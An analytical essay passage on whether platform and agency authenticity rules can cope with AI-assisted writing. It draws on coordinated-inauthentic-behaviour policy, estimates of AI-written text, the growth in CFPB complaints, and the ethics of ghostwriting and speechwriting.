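# Can authenticity-based platform rules survive widespread AI-assisted writing?

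## What is an authenticity rule, and what does AI-assisted writing put in doubt?

Under an authenticity rule, a platform or public agency judges a message by whether its source is what it appears to be, not by its content. Social media companies use such rules to remove networks of accounts that mislead people about who is speaking. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has the best-known version and will take down pages of ordinary political opinion if the people behind them are hiding who they are. Public agencies have a related concern. In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a proposed regulation, take public comments and consider them before making the regulation final, a procedure called notice and comment. A comment submitted in the name of someone who never approved it misleads the agency about who holds the view.

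Both kinds of institution now receive a great deal of AI-assisted writing: text that a person had a language model (the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) draft, rewrite or translate, then published or submitted under their own name. The person exists and endorses the message but did not choose all of its words. Whether the message is authentic depends on which of several meanings of "authentic" applies, and people rarely had to tell these meanings apart before.

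### Why platforms judge the source

The reasoning took its present shape after Russian-linked groups posing as other people bought Facebook advertisements around the 2016 US election. Facebook gave Congress more than 3,000 of the ads and estimated that 10 million people in the United States had seen at least one. In *Hard Questions*, the company's public explanation, Schrage (2017) conceded that many of the ads broke no content rule and that most could have stayed up had "authentic individuals, anywhere" run them. The rule did not depend on nationality. Organisations such as UNICEF and Oxfam also advertise their views abroad, and Facebook said it would have removed a disguised American operation too.

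In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (October 2019), Gleicher wrote on the company's behalf that most of what covert campaigns share "isn't provably false, and would in fact be acceptable political discourse" if authentic audiences shared it. The company acts on behaviour rather than content: concealing the organisation behind a campaign, making it look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or evading enforcement.

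A content rule would miss the harm of a covert campaign, which works through what readers infer about the people posting. A reader who comes across forty posts opposing a rent cap weighs the arguments, but also infers that forty people hold this view, that they reached it more or less separately, and that no landlord is paying any of them. A fact-checker could go through all forty posts and find nothing to correct, because they can't mark "I oppose the rent cap" false. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) object to the word "disinformation" mainly because coordinated accounts can distort what people think is popular without altering any content. François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, an influential working paper on classifying online deception, described the aim of deceptive behaviour as letting a few actors have the apparent impact of many.

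Free speech is also a reason to base rules on sources rather than content. François observed that governments have struggled to define the "harmful content" they want to regulate, and that human rights law protects much of it. A rule about sources lets a company act against a campaign without ruling on its opinions, and Meta's present standard accordingly applies "agnostic of content or ideology" (Meta, *Inauthentic Behavior*). However, outsiders can check very little under such a rule, because anyone can read a post but mostly only the platform can see how the accounts behind it behave.

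The neutrality of such rules is open to dispute. In the 2020 law review article *Bad Actors*, Sarah Haan classifies them as speaker-based regulation of speech because they favour "authentic" speakers over "inauthentic" ones, and argues that they leave as much room for viewpoint discrimination as ordinary content moderation does. She points out that US law forbids foreign interference in elections whether or not the foreigner uses a false identity, so Facebook made its own choice to treat disguise as the offence. The company also had a commercial interest in that choice, because it sells advertising based on accurate data about real people.

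Haan's most awkward example is a Facebook page called "Conservative Alabama Politics", which political liberals ran to reach conservative voters. Facebook treated it as coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB), its term for sophisticated networks in which false identities are central and the operators try to evade detection, even though the liberals used their real names. The argument about the forty posts still holds, since readers do draw those inferences and campaigns do exploit them, but somebody has to decide which disguises count as inauthentic. In a Slate article excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does "Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior" Actually Mean?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek wrote that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree" and that defining them involves a value judgment.

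Using a pen name is not necessarily misrepresentation. François warned against treating anonymity as the problem, because anonymity protects vulnerable speakers and well-funded operators can get around a ban on it. Malkamäki and colleagues add that a person who stays anonymous to hide from a totalitarian regime is not misrepresenting anything unless they pretend to be somebody else.

### Five questions in one word

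Much of the trouble with "authentic" is that it has several meanings. The list below separates them as a provisional way to sort cases, and is not taken from any platform's rules.

1. Identity: is the sender who the sender claims to be?
2. Endorsement: does the named person knowingly approve this particular message?
3. Numbers: is the apparent number of supporters real?
4. Sponsorship: is there a hidden sponsor?
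5. Wording: who chose the words?

Examples of astroturfing (organised advocacy that hides its sponsor or size to look like spontaneous public opinion) show that the answers vary independently. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) describes Friends of Glass, which presented itself as a movement of European citizens in favour of glass bottles but was run by a public relations agency for the bottle manufacturers. The citizens who joined were real and meant what they said, and their numbers were not inflated, but the sponsor was hidden. In 2014 the Canadian telecoms company Bell encouraged its employees to post favourable reviews of its apps. The reviewers were real, but readers could not tell that they worked for Bell. In the opposite case, tweets opposing a union supposedly came from Amazon employees. Anyone could see that Amazon stood to gain, but it was doubtful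 that the employees were genuine.

Alloing and colleagues place such cases on two scales, one for the authenticity of the public and one for the sincerity of the sponsor. Malkamäki and colleagues use four dimensions: distortion of content, of actors and of processes, plus covertness. Facebook's October 2019 update separated CIB from other inauthentic behaviour, such as spam and fake engagement. A year later, in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Gleicher explained that CIB typically misleads people about who is behind an operation, while other inauthentic behaviour, often run for money, mainly inflates the distribution of content. This is close to the difference between identity and numbers. Gleicher also acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

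None of these schemes treats word choice as a separate element of authenticity, but ordinary usage does. In the experiment behind *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people replied to posts sceptical of vaccines, either unaided or in one of three AI-assisted conditions. All three AI-assisted groups rated their replies as more effective but less authentic than the unaided group did. Help with the wording was enough to lower the authenticity rating, since the groups did not differ in whether the writers were real people or in who was paying for the message. The writers were judging their own text, so the ratings do not settle how readers would see it.

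Designers of writing software use the word similarly. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a writing platform that logs how a document was produced, defines "writing authenticity" as a match between that production history and the claims made about who wrote what, with which tools and under what rules. Under this definition, a real citizen's sincere comment could still be inauthentic if the citizen falsely claimed to have written it alone.

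Both senses of authenticity now appear in platform policies. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, reviewed the policy pages of 40 popular social media platforms and found that just over two-thirds had explicit provisions on AI-generated content, many of them about disclosure. Their category includes text written by a person with a model as well as text produced by a model alone. Drafting a post with a chatbot does not misrepresent who is behind an account, but a user who reads that a site values authenticity and that AI content needs a label could reasonably conclude that it is a lesser form of running a fake account.

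### Who is the speaker?

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) named three roles that the word "speaker" usually covers. The animator physically produces the words. The author selects the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is committed to what is said.

*Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) gives the example of a press secretary who delivers a text that a speechwriter wrote and the head of state is responsible for. In casual conversation one person fills all three roles, so people seldom notice that there are three. Goffman pointed out that people can be committed to words they did not write. An interpreter may translate a speech that the original speaker fully stands behind but someone else wrote.

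Goffman's roles correspond to three of the five questions. Identity concerns whether the apparent principal exists and is the real one, endorsement concerns whether the principal has taken on the commitment, and wording concerns who the author is. Goffman was analysing single utterances, mostly face to face, so he didn't need a role for the size of a crowd. A hidden sponsor fits a little better, because he added that a principal speaks in a particular capacity, as a member of a group or the holder of an office, and can switch capacities mid-conversation. The Bell employees were real principals, but they spoke in the wrong capacity.

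The author is one part of Goffman's scheme that doesn't fit AI-assisted writing neatly, because his author selects both the sentiments and the words. A person who tells a chatbot to complain about a broken boiler chooses the sentiment but leaves most of the wording to the chatbot, so the two share the author's role.

### Five cases

In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Étienne Brown distinguishes a person talking with a chatbot from a user publishing AI-generated material elsewhere, such as on social media. Debates over AI and speech tend to mix these situations, but Brown says they raise different questions. Authenticity rules mainly concern publication, where third parties have to decide how to take the text. The invented cases below all involve publication.

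- Case A: a tenant has a chatbot draft a comment on a proposed housing rule, edits the draft and posts it under the tenant's own name.
- Case B: an association's software writes 20,000 different letters to an agency, and each signer approves a letter before it goes out.
- Case C: the association uses the same software but skips the approval, so that letters go out in the names of people who never saw them.
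- Case D: a firm runs 200 invented personas on a social network, and a language model writes what they post.
- Case E: a person gives an AI agent, software that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, blanket permission to post on the person's account. It posts every day and the person does not check.

| Case | Is the sender as claimed? | Does the named person endorse the message? | Is the number of supporters real? | Is there a hidden sponsor? | Who chose the words? |
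|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes, one | No | Chatbot and tenant |
| B | Yes | Yes, letter by letter | Yes, 20,000 | Only if the letters conceal the association's part | The software |
| C | No | No | Unknown, since nobody asked them | Yes, the association | The software |
| D | No | There is no such person | No, one firm looks like 200 people | Yes, the firm and any client | The language model |
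| E | The account holder is real, but software does the posting | The practice, not each post | Yes, one | No | The agent |

Without AI, the last column would have listed the tenant, the association's staff (in both B and C), the firm's employees and the account holder. AI now writes some or all of the text in every row. The other columns vary from case to case, but in A to D their entries would be the same if people had written everything. For example, the personas in case D would be just as fake if employees had written their posts.

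In those four cases, AI has changed how much a reader can learn from the text. Without a language model, an association would probably have sent the same form letter 20,000 times, and the agency would have recognized a campaign at once. People who wanted to send distinct letters had to write them, so variety was some evidence of separate effort. In case B, the 20,000 signers are real, but the variety comes from software. An official who assumes each signer wrote their own letter is wrong about the wording but not the number of signers, and it is debatable whether anyone deceived that official.

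The difficulty is clearest in cases B and C, because a letter from one could match a letter from the other word for word. The difference is whether a particular person approved the letter, which the text doesn't show. This problem predates language models. The term "astroturfing" goes back to 1985, when Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas received many letters against a plan to raise taxes on alcohol and reportedly dismissed them as "generated mail". Alloing and colleagues leave open whether the liquor lobby wrote and mailed the letters itself, paid others to do so, or wrote them for citizens to sign and post. They also leave open whether the story is accurate.

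Case E, the least familiar of the five, also complicates the identity question. Malkamäki and colleagues count deception about a user's autonomy as a distortion of the actor, alongside impersonation. A reader who assumes that a person wrote each morning's post is wrong about who is acting, even though the name on the account is correct. In Goffman's terms, the agent is both animator and author, and may well be choosing the sentiments along with the words. The account holder is only the principal, a role taken on in advance for opinions the holder may not have read. A person can be answerable for a message without having approved it, as an employer can be for an employee's letter. The older cases seldom forced anyone to decide whether being answerable in that way amounts to endorsement.

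## How much of what people post and submit is now written with AI?

Estimates of AI's share of recent writing range from about 1% to about half, depending on the kind of text and how researchers detect AI. All of them measure wording, so the totals don't distinguish the tenant in case A from the firm with invented personas in case D.

Researchers rarely see anyone drafting, so they infer AI use from the finished text. Some run each text in a sample through an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates how much of the text a language model generated or edited. Others estimate the AI-written share of a whole collection by comparing its wording with known human and AI writing. Both methods mistake some human writing for AI writing, and these errors matter most when the true share of AI writing is small.

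### Web pages and social media posts

In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the detector Open Pangram on 10,000 English-language webpages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10%. Many of the pages predated ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the share among pages published since then was over a third. Around one in ten .com pages showed these signs in 2026, compared with about 1% of .gov pages. The detector had already flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, so the .gov figure may be little more than detector error. That figure also covers only what agencies publish, not the letters and comments they receive.

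The digital marketing agency Graphite estimated that about half of news articles, blog posts and listicles were mainly AI-generated, and that this share had stayed level for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). This is consistent with the Pew result. Graphite counted only articles, and the AI share of the whole web can keep growing while the AI share of new pages stays level, because old human-written pages make up less of the total each year.

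For social media, the best-known figure is that AI wrote more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts. It comes from Pangram, an AI detection company, as Fortune (2026) noted. According to 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram gathered about a million posts through a browser extension, from users who had agreed to share what they saw. The technology news site The Decoder published Pangram's breakdown for April to June 2026, which gives the share of posts that the detector classed as fully AI-generated.

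| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

People who install an AI detector in their browser are unlikely to be typical users, and the posts they see are not a random sample because a platform's algorithm selects them. The Pew researchers also used a Pangram model, so their result is not fully independent support for Pangram's numbers.

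People on LinkedIn, which tops the table, mostly post under their own names and job titles. 404 Media reported that people use AI more in professional settings where they use their real identity. If so, a rule against AI wording would mainly affect identifiable people writing about their jobs.

### How readers respond on LinkedIn

In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated With Greater Engagement and Productivity* (November 2026), Wu, Ng and colleagues tested whether readers reward or punish posts written with AI. They analyzed 995,629 public LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 authors between June 2025 and February 2026. They scored each post with EditLens, a detector that Pangram developed with other researchers. EditLens sorts text into four ordered classes, from human-written to AI-generated, and the researchers converted its output into a score from 0 to 1.

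As a check, they also scored 109,355 posts from 2012 to 2022, all written before ChatGPT's release. EditLens classified 6.6% of these as AI-generated, compared with 23.2% of the recent posts. If it mislabels human writing at the same rate in the recent posts, about 18% of them were actually AI-generated, or somewhat more if it also misses some AI-generated posts. That is well below Pangram's 30% to 41%, although the samples differ.

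The middle of the scale is a bigger problem for measuring AI-assisted writing. EditLens classed only 42% of the posts from before ChatGPT as human-written, and scored about half as if AI had edited them to some degree. It can show that LinkedIn posts as a whole have shifted towards AI, but a middling score is weak evidence that a particular person had help.

The main analysis compared posts by the same author, which removes stable differences between people such as fame or profession. Each 0.1 rise in the AI score was associated with 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments), or about one more reaction or comment on the median post, which drew 76. Ten features of the posts accounted for 92.4% of this association. Post length alone accounted for 59.9%, and links for 34.0%. Posts with higher scores were longer and less often contained a link, and posts with links drew less engagement.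 Requests to comment, share or follow, together with closing questions, accounted for less than 5%. Once Wu and colleagues held all ten features constant, the score had no detectable relation to total engagement and only a small one to comments.

Wu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each author's posting period for 44,936 authors. Authors whose average score rose by at least 0.1 gained 5.6% in engagement per post, while those whose score fell by that much lost 6.4%. Authors with rising scores also posted 10.7% more often, which the researchers read as a gain in productivity. However, authors with falling scores posted 4.5% more often too, while those whose scores barely moved posted less. Authors whose scores changed in either direction therefore posted more, which fits poorly with the idea that AI alone drove the increase.

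None of this shows that AI use causes engagement, because nobody assigned authors to use AI. As Wu and colleagues acknowledge, an author who badly wants a post to do well may use AI on it and also put more effort into it in other ways. The analysis of the ten features has the same weakness. Longer posts tend to have both higher scores and more engagement, but the analysis doesn't establish whether AI made them longer. Given how EditLens scored the old posts, a careful and polished post might score higher even if its author didn't use a chatbot. The posts in the study did not disclose AI use, and readers might respond differently to posts labeled as AI-assisted.

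Heavy AI users wrote less about politics. Wu and colleagues compared the fifth of authors with the highest average EditLens scores with the fifth with the lowest, 21,394 people in each. Politics was the main topic of 1.6% of the heavy users' posts and 5.9% of the light users' posts. Labour and employment was the main topic of 18.9% of the heavy users' posts and 12.3% of the light users'. Perhaps people prefer to use their own words when they argue about politics. It's also possible that those who post about politics on a professional network are an unusual group, or that political posts have a style that EditLens scores as human.

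### Complaints, press releases and job adverts

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in four large collections, dating from January 2022 to September 2024, was written with AI assistance. By the end of that period, the estimated share was roughly 18% in consumer complaints about financial companies (from a collection of 687,241), up to 24% in corporate press releases, nearly 14% in United Nations press releases, and just below 10% in small firms' job adverts. These are shares of text, so they don't directly show what share of complainants or companies used AI.

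*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a longer account of the same research, reports tests of the method on mixtures of complaints with known shares of AI text. The method estimated 1.8% when the true share was zero and 4.6% when it was 2.5%. An overestimate of about two percentage points matters little for the 18% figure, but it matters a lot for the figure for job adverts from firms of all sizes, which was only about 3%.

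Liang and colleagues found that growth levelled off during 2024, and suggested that either people who wanted these tools already had them or newer models' writing had become harder to recognise. Later data could help to decide between these explanations, but complaints will be harder for outsiders to study. In August 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting companies, said that it would stop publishing complainants' narratives because it was concerned that the information is one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*).

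The most recent evidence on submissions to government is a count of cases, not an estimate of the share written with AI. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, searched public records in 12 countries for surges in demand that officials or reputable outside sources blamed on AI. They found 84 surges, in areas from court claims to freedom-of-information requests. In 87% of them, language models made legally sophisticated text easy to produce, and in almost all, people still handled the rest of the process by hand. The researchers had so far seen little sign of agents that navigate government websites on their own. They also wrote that their method does not support causal or quantitative claims about AI's effect, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT.

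### The fivefold rise in complaints

*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, October 2026) reported that complaints to the CFPB had increased fivefold by September 2026 because ordinary people now had AI tools to file them. Chen credited this to Schmitz's research and gave no starting year for the increase.

CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) lists about 352,400 complaints received in 2019, 994,000 in 2021, 1,657,600 in 2023, 3,187,900 in 2024 and 6,635,400 in 2025. The 2025 total is four times that of 2023 and 6.7 times that of 2021, so a fivefold rise would fit a starting point in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The growth is real, but that starting point leaves out the near-tripling between 2019 and 2021, which chatbots can't have caused.

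The bureau's explanation differs from Chen's. Credit and consumer reporting made up 88% of complaints in 2025, and the bureau blames much of the growth on misuse of the complaint process by credit repair firms, which promise to improve customers' credit records. CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) also cites social media personalities who give credit advice, more complainants, more repeat complainants, and more complaints filed in one sitting (a single form can go to four companies). The bureau mentions language models and AI agents as a further complication but gives no figures for them. Its emphasis on misuse calls for some caution because it was restricting access to the complaint process when it gave this account.

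If 18% of all complaints in 2024 were AI-assisted, and nobody would have filed any of them without a chatbot, AI would explain roughly 574,000 complaints, well under half of that year's increase of 1.5 million. The second assumption surely overstates AI's share, since some of those people would have complained anyway. But the calculation also misses people who only asked a chatbot where to complain, because that leaves no trace in the wording. Liang and colleagues' data also stop before 2025, when complaints doubled again. The causes overlap as well, because a credit repair firm can use a language model too.

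The CFPB cares more about who files a complaint than who words it. It stops processing complaints when it has reason to believe that a third party is hiding its involvement. The CFPB says companies sent back about 63,200 complaints in 2025, saying that an unauthorised third party was involved, though a single credit reporting agency made more than 60% of those returns. These complaints resemble the unapproved letters in case C, while a complaint that a real customer drafted with a chatbot is closer to case A.

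### Who uses the help, and what they gain

The texts seldom record a writer's schooling or first language, so the evidence on who uses AI is indirect. Liang and colleagues matched complaints to local data by postal code. AI use was slightly higher in urban areas and somewhat higher where fewer residents had degrees. That would fit the idea that chatbots help people who find official prose difficult, but area averages don't show which residents used one.

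The closest evidence on second-language writers comes from comparing LinkedIn posts by the country on the author's profile. Wu and colleagues found average AI scores between 0.51 and 0.55 for authors in Bangladesh, Nigeria, Pakistan and India, who post almost entirely in English, against 0.49 in the United States and 0.48 in the United Kingdom. English posts by Dutch and German authors also scored slightly above American ones, while those by French authors scored below them. Brazil had the highest average, 0.589, but few of its posts were in English, and those averaged 0.483. These differences are small compared with the variation between individual posts. Many English speakers in India or Nigeria are also not second-language writers in any useful sense, and a detector that mistakes second-language prose for AI writing could produce the same pattern.

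Court filings show more clearly what AI assistance does. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines 12,451 complaints by people representing themselves in US federal civil cases. Among complaints that plaintiffs wrote freely, those with signs of AI had a median legal citation density of 6.01, against 3.98 for complaints from before AI. On standard court forms, the complaints with signs of AI had a lower density. A higher citation density makes a complaint look more like a lawyer's work, but it doesn't necessarily make the case stronger.

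Schmitz and colleagues describe a similar result in Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits. Claimants challenge refusals more often now that it is easy, but there is no evidence that they win more often. The clearest gain is that people once deterred by complicated rules and legal language can now file.

### Political posts, petitions and public comments

Researchers have measured AI use least in political posts, petitions and public consultations, where authenticity rules matter most. LinkedIn has little political content, and Pangram's figures for X and Reddit do not separate political posts from the rest. Most people who sign petitions add only a name, so there is often no text to measure. Schmitz and colleagues' collection includes public consultations, among them British local plans, German environmental reviews and Japan's energy plan, but only cases where somebody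 noticed and blamed AI. The collection doesn't show what share of comments were AI-assisted, and officials are more likely to notice clumsy AI text than good AI text. There are individual cases of AI-written comments on proposed rules, such as those sent to the US Internal Revenue Service, but little direct measurement.

Better sampling would solve only part of this, because detectors need a minimum amount of text. Wu and colleagues therefore excluded posts under 50 words, about 406,000 of the 1.4 million they had collected. Pangram's breakdown by platform also starts at 50 words. Much political argument online, including most replies and many comments to agencies, is shorter than that.

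## What do ghostwriting and speechwriting norms allow, and do they apply to AI?

Even if we knew exactly how many posts and comments were AI-assisted, we would still have to decide whether the help makes them less authentic. People have argued about help from human writers for much longer. In Athens in the fifth century BC, litigants had no lawyers and had to recite their own speeches from memory, so some paid a professional to write one. Lysias, the best known, fitted each speech to the client's personality so it would sound like the client's own words.

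*Ghostwriting and the Ethics of Authenticity* (Knapp and Hulbert, 2017) defines ghostwriting as one person writing material for another who takes the credit, where both agree to keep the writer's role hidden. It differs from plagiarism because the writer has consented. A speech no longer counts as ghostwritten if the speaker openly credits the writer, but speakers rarely do.

### The charge of deception

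The best-known argument against the practice comes from a 1961 article by Ernest Bormann, an American scholar of public speaking, which Knapp and Hulbert quote at length. Bormann assumes that voters get to know candidates through what they say and write. He imagines a speech that displays quiet humour, worldliness and a sharp mind, each supplied by a different collaborator. If the candidate lacks those qualities, the speech is "a deceit", even if every statement in it is true, because the deception concerns the speaker's abilities.

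Bormann also thought the public was inconsistent. Universities condemn students who hand in papers written by someone else, while audiences applaud presidents and business leaders who do much the same with their speeches. He concluded that these speeches are apparently "not to be taken as representative of honest, independent ability and achievement".

One speechwriter's account gives Bormann some support. For *Ghosting Authenticity*, Bruss (2011) interviewed Alan Perlman, a trained linguist who wrote for executives at General Motors and Kraft. Perlman studied each client's vocabulary and sentence patterns, then their favourite ways of making a point, such as jokes or historical stories, and finally how much they knew outside business. One client's wife told her husband she couldn't believe he hadn't written the speech himself.

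Perlman's standard was plausibility. An executive could claim to recall a speech by Winston Churchill without having read it, as long as he might have come across it. Perlman described a speech in defence of the humanities by Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors, as "my speech". It drew on Perlman's education, and he made it believable by having Smith speak as a layman. He estimated that no more than a tenth of his speeches were his own in this way. Bruss expects that critics such as Bormann would judge the Smith speech harshly because it did not show listeners the speaker's true self.

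### The defence from responsibility

Defenders usually reply that nobody is fooled. In WORLD's *I was a ghost*, a former DuPont speechwriter sums up this defense as "No deception, no foul," recalling that everyone knew the company's top executives, who were trained chemists, didn't write their own speeches.

The main evidence on what audiences expect is a 1996 survey of business students by Linda Riley and Stuart Brown, which Knapp and Hulbert summarise. Most of the students expected people in important positions to use speechwriters, and their average guess was that 84% did. Most also assumed that the speaker took an active part in developing the speech. Even so, the students found the practice less than fully acceptable, and they were more sceptical about speakers who gave the writer no credit. Other people may be less accepting than business students. In *Everyone is afraid of ghosts*,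 on the speechwriting site Pro Rhetoric, a contributor recalls explaining the job to a ten-year-old daughter, who immediately called it wrong.

Audiences may know that speechwriters exist without taking them into account when they judge a speech. *The ethics of speechwriting in the contemporary practice of the profession* (Świątczak-Wasilewska, 2024) cites an earlier scholar's remark that most speeches would lose much of their effect if the speaker closed by thanking the writer. If audiences had already taken the writer's contribution into account, the thanks would make little difference.

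The better defence is that the speaker takes responsibility for the speech. Most of Riley and Brown's students thought that the speaker was ultimately responsible for the commitments in a speech, whoever wrote it. Goffman calls the person in this position the principal, who stands behind words that someone else may have chosen. If a prime minister promises to build a hospital, voters can hold the prime minister to it without knowing who drafted the sentence. This defence does not answer Bormann's charge, because taking responsibility for a witty speech does not make the speaker witty.

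Świątczak-Wasilewska asked twenty speechwriters, recruited through two professional conferences, about the charge that their work is deceptive. Twelve worked for governments and five for businesses, and they came from several European countries as well as the United States, Canada and Australia. Most rejected the charge, some of them as "ridiculous" or "stupid". One compared speechwriting to surgery, saying that nobody takes out their own gall bladder. The comparison misses Bormann's point, since people don't judge a patient's character by the surgery. The respondents also had a professional interest in the answer, so their replies are more useful as a description of the standards by which speechwriters judge their own work than as evidence on whether the practice is deceptive.

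### When people accept the help

Taken together, the surveys and the speechwriters' accounts suggest four conditions under which people generally accept ghostwriting:

1. The audience knows that people in the speaker's position use writers, even if it doesn't know who wrote a particular speech.
2. The speaker takes part in preparing the message and approves it.
3. The words fit what the speaker believes.
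4. The speaker answers for the words afterwards.

Świątczak-Wasilewska's respondents cared most that the speaker took part in preparing the speech and approved it. A speechwriter for a Swedish prime minister described spending hours talking with him or her about what to say and how to say it. The speechwriter for the University of Cambridge's vice-chancellor held that "No speech should ever be delivered that the speaker does not entirely endorse". Respondents saw an ethical problem when speaker and writer hardly worked together. In practice, speakers and writers often have little contact, and a Canadian government speechwriter complained that the approval process often removes whatever made a speech sound like the speaker.

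The profession's own rules are looser about disclosure to audiences. In *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics* (2020), the Professional Speechwriters Association conceded that the work "is and always will be ethically fraught". Under the code, speechwriters serve listeners as well as the speaker, confront clients who want to include deceptive, misleading or false material, and keep client matters as confidential as the client wishes. The code does not require them to tell an audience that a writer was involved, so audiences have to rely on their general awareness of the practice.

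The conditions are easiest to see when speakers break them. Campaigning for president in 1920, Warren Harding stopped in the middle of a speech to admit that he had never seen it before and didn't believe what he had just said. In another of Knapp and Hulbert's examples, the head of a $50 billion company read out a talk on ethical issues in her industry without having looked at it beforehand. The audience didn't find out, but the speechwriter told the host afterwards. She may well have agreed with every word, but neither she nor anyone else could have known that before she spoke.

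The columnist Drew Pearson reported a similar lapse in October 1964, in a column excerpted in Pro Rhetoric's *They simply write what they want Goldwater to say*. Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, told a friend that he was holding back an attack on President Johnson until he saw how the public reacted. A few hours later, reporters received the text of his next speech, which repeated the attack.

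Congressman Ron Paul's newsletters are an example of someone accepting credit for writing without taking responsibility for it. They were published under his name and included several racist passages in the early 1990s. When these resurfaced during his 2012 presidential campaign, his spokesman said Paul had not written, edited or authorised them and was responsible only for not paying closer attention. Many commentators were unimpressed, and a writer in *Forbes* argued that someone who publishes a personal newsletter has to make sure it reflects their views. By that standard, Paul could be responsible for the passages even if he never endorsed them.

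A message can also meet all four conditions and still mislead. As Oklahoma's attorney general, Scott Pruitt wrote to the US Environmental Protection Agency accusing it of overestimating air pollution from energy companies in his state. In 2014 *The New York Times* showed that the letter closely followed a draft from one of those companies, Devon Energy. Officials commonly have help with letters, and Pruitt signed this one and may have believed it. The objection was that a company with money at stake had spoken through a public office without saying so. Some of Świątczak-Wasilewska's respondents similarly said that a speech written by lobbyists or sponsors could compromise the speaker's independence. The four conditions therefore need a fifth, that the helper has no hidden interest in the message.

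### When people condemn it

In *Ghostwriting as a Critical Lens*, a dissertation on professional and academic writing, Grimm (2022) imagines three people who lack time to write. A finance chief at a start-up has a blog post to publish, a doctoral candidate with a full teaching load has a dissertation to finish, and a student with a full-time job has an essay due the next day. All three could pay for help, but the literature on ghostwriting excuses only the finance chief. Grimm rejects this exemption, arguing that ghostwriting is inherently deceitful and devalues the labour of writing.

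Much of the difference comes from what readers use the text for. A lecturer marks an essay to find out what the student can do, which it can't show if somebody else wrote it. Investors reading the finance chief's post mainly want to know how the company is doing. Grimm still has a point about the finance chief, because in the example the post also appears automatically among the recent projects on the chief's LinkedIn profile, where it looks like evidence of ability.

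John F. Kennedy won a Pulitzer Prize in 1957 for *Profiles in Courage*. His aide Ted Sorensen swore in an affidavit that he was not the author, but revealed fifty years later that he had drafted most of the chapters. Sorensen had also received half the royalties. People who accept ghostwritten campaign speeches may reasonably object to a ghostwritten book that wins a prize.

In medicine, readers rely on the named author's independent judgment. A reader's comment under Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* (2010) gives a second-hand account, based on a friend's job, in which a drug company hires an agency to write an article and the agency then finds an expert to approve the text and lend a name. The expert may sincerely agree with the article, but its readers don't know that the company commissioned it. The American Medical Writers Association accepts professional help with wording if papers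 acknowledge writers who contribute substantially, with their permission, and disclose relevant financial relationships.

In a January 2026 guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Ch. Mahmood Anwar asked whether researchers are engaging in ghost authorship if they submit an article that a language model largely drafted and don't clearly say so. They might be hiding how little of the work they did. But the more serious fault in medical ghostwriting is that the writer works for the drug's maker, which is not normally true of a chatbot.

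Disclosing AI use may not make it acceptable in a condolence message. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University emailed its students about the importance of caring for one another. A note in small type at the bottom said the text was "paraphrased from OpenAI's ChatGPT". One student objected to getting a computer to write such a message "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself". The university apologised and opened an investigation. Anderson (2026), a professor of English, recounts the episode in *What if I told you the 'AI slop' debate was over 100 years old?* and concludes that readers still want the words to come from the mind of the person named.

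That conclusion seems too broad, because people accept many staff-written messages without complaint. University administrators often have staff draft their emails, and students would probably have tolerated a message from the press office. But a press officer would at least have had to think about the shooting to write it. The students seem to have wanted evidence that somebody had done so, and they learned from the note in small type that perhaps nobody had. Vanderbilt also suffered for its honesty, which gives other universities a reason to leave out such a note.

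Knapp and Hulbert find similar discomfort over ghostwritten sermons and love letters. One company they describe charged $600 a month to write a client's dating profile and messages, and guaranteed two dates. A chief executive's job is to run a company, but a preacher's job includes working out what to tell the congregation, and a suitor's letters are evidence of what the suitor is like.

### Form letters and petitions

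Form letters and petitions are an accepted kind of mass ghostwriting, in which a campaign group writes a text and thousands of people sign it. The signers contribute almost nothing to the wording, but they decide whether to sign, they agree with the demand, and they can be asked about it later.

Strictly speaking, most form letters fall outside Knapp and Hulbert's definition, because the writer's role is not invisible. An official who opens forty identical letters can see that one person or group wrote the text. Knapp and Hulbert make a similar point about prayers and creeds, which worshippers recite without deceiving anyone because the origins of the words are well known.

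A form letter therefore gives a fairly accurate idea of how much the sender did. An official can count the signature as a sign of support and give little weight to the prose. Many signers doubtless skim or skip the text, but this does limited harm because the official isn't relying on them to have studied it. A printed sympathy card works the same way. Everyone knows a stranger wrote the verse, and the bereaved family values the card because somebody remembered to choose, sign and post it.

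The signer of an AI-assisted letter, like the signer of a form letter, may have written little of the text. The signature is worth as much as before, but the reader can no longer tell how much the sender wrote, because the letter can look like individual correspondence.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

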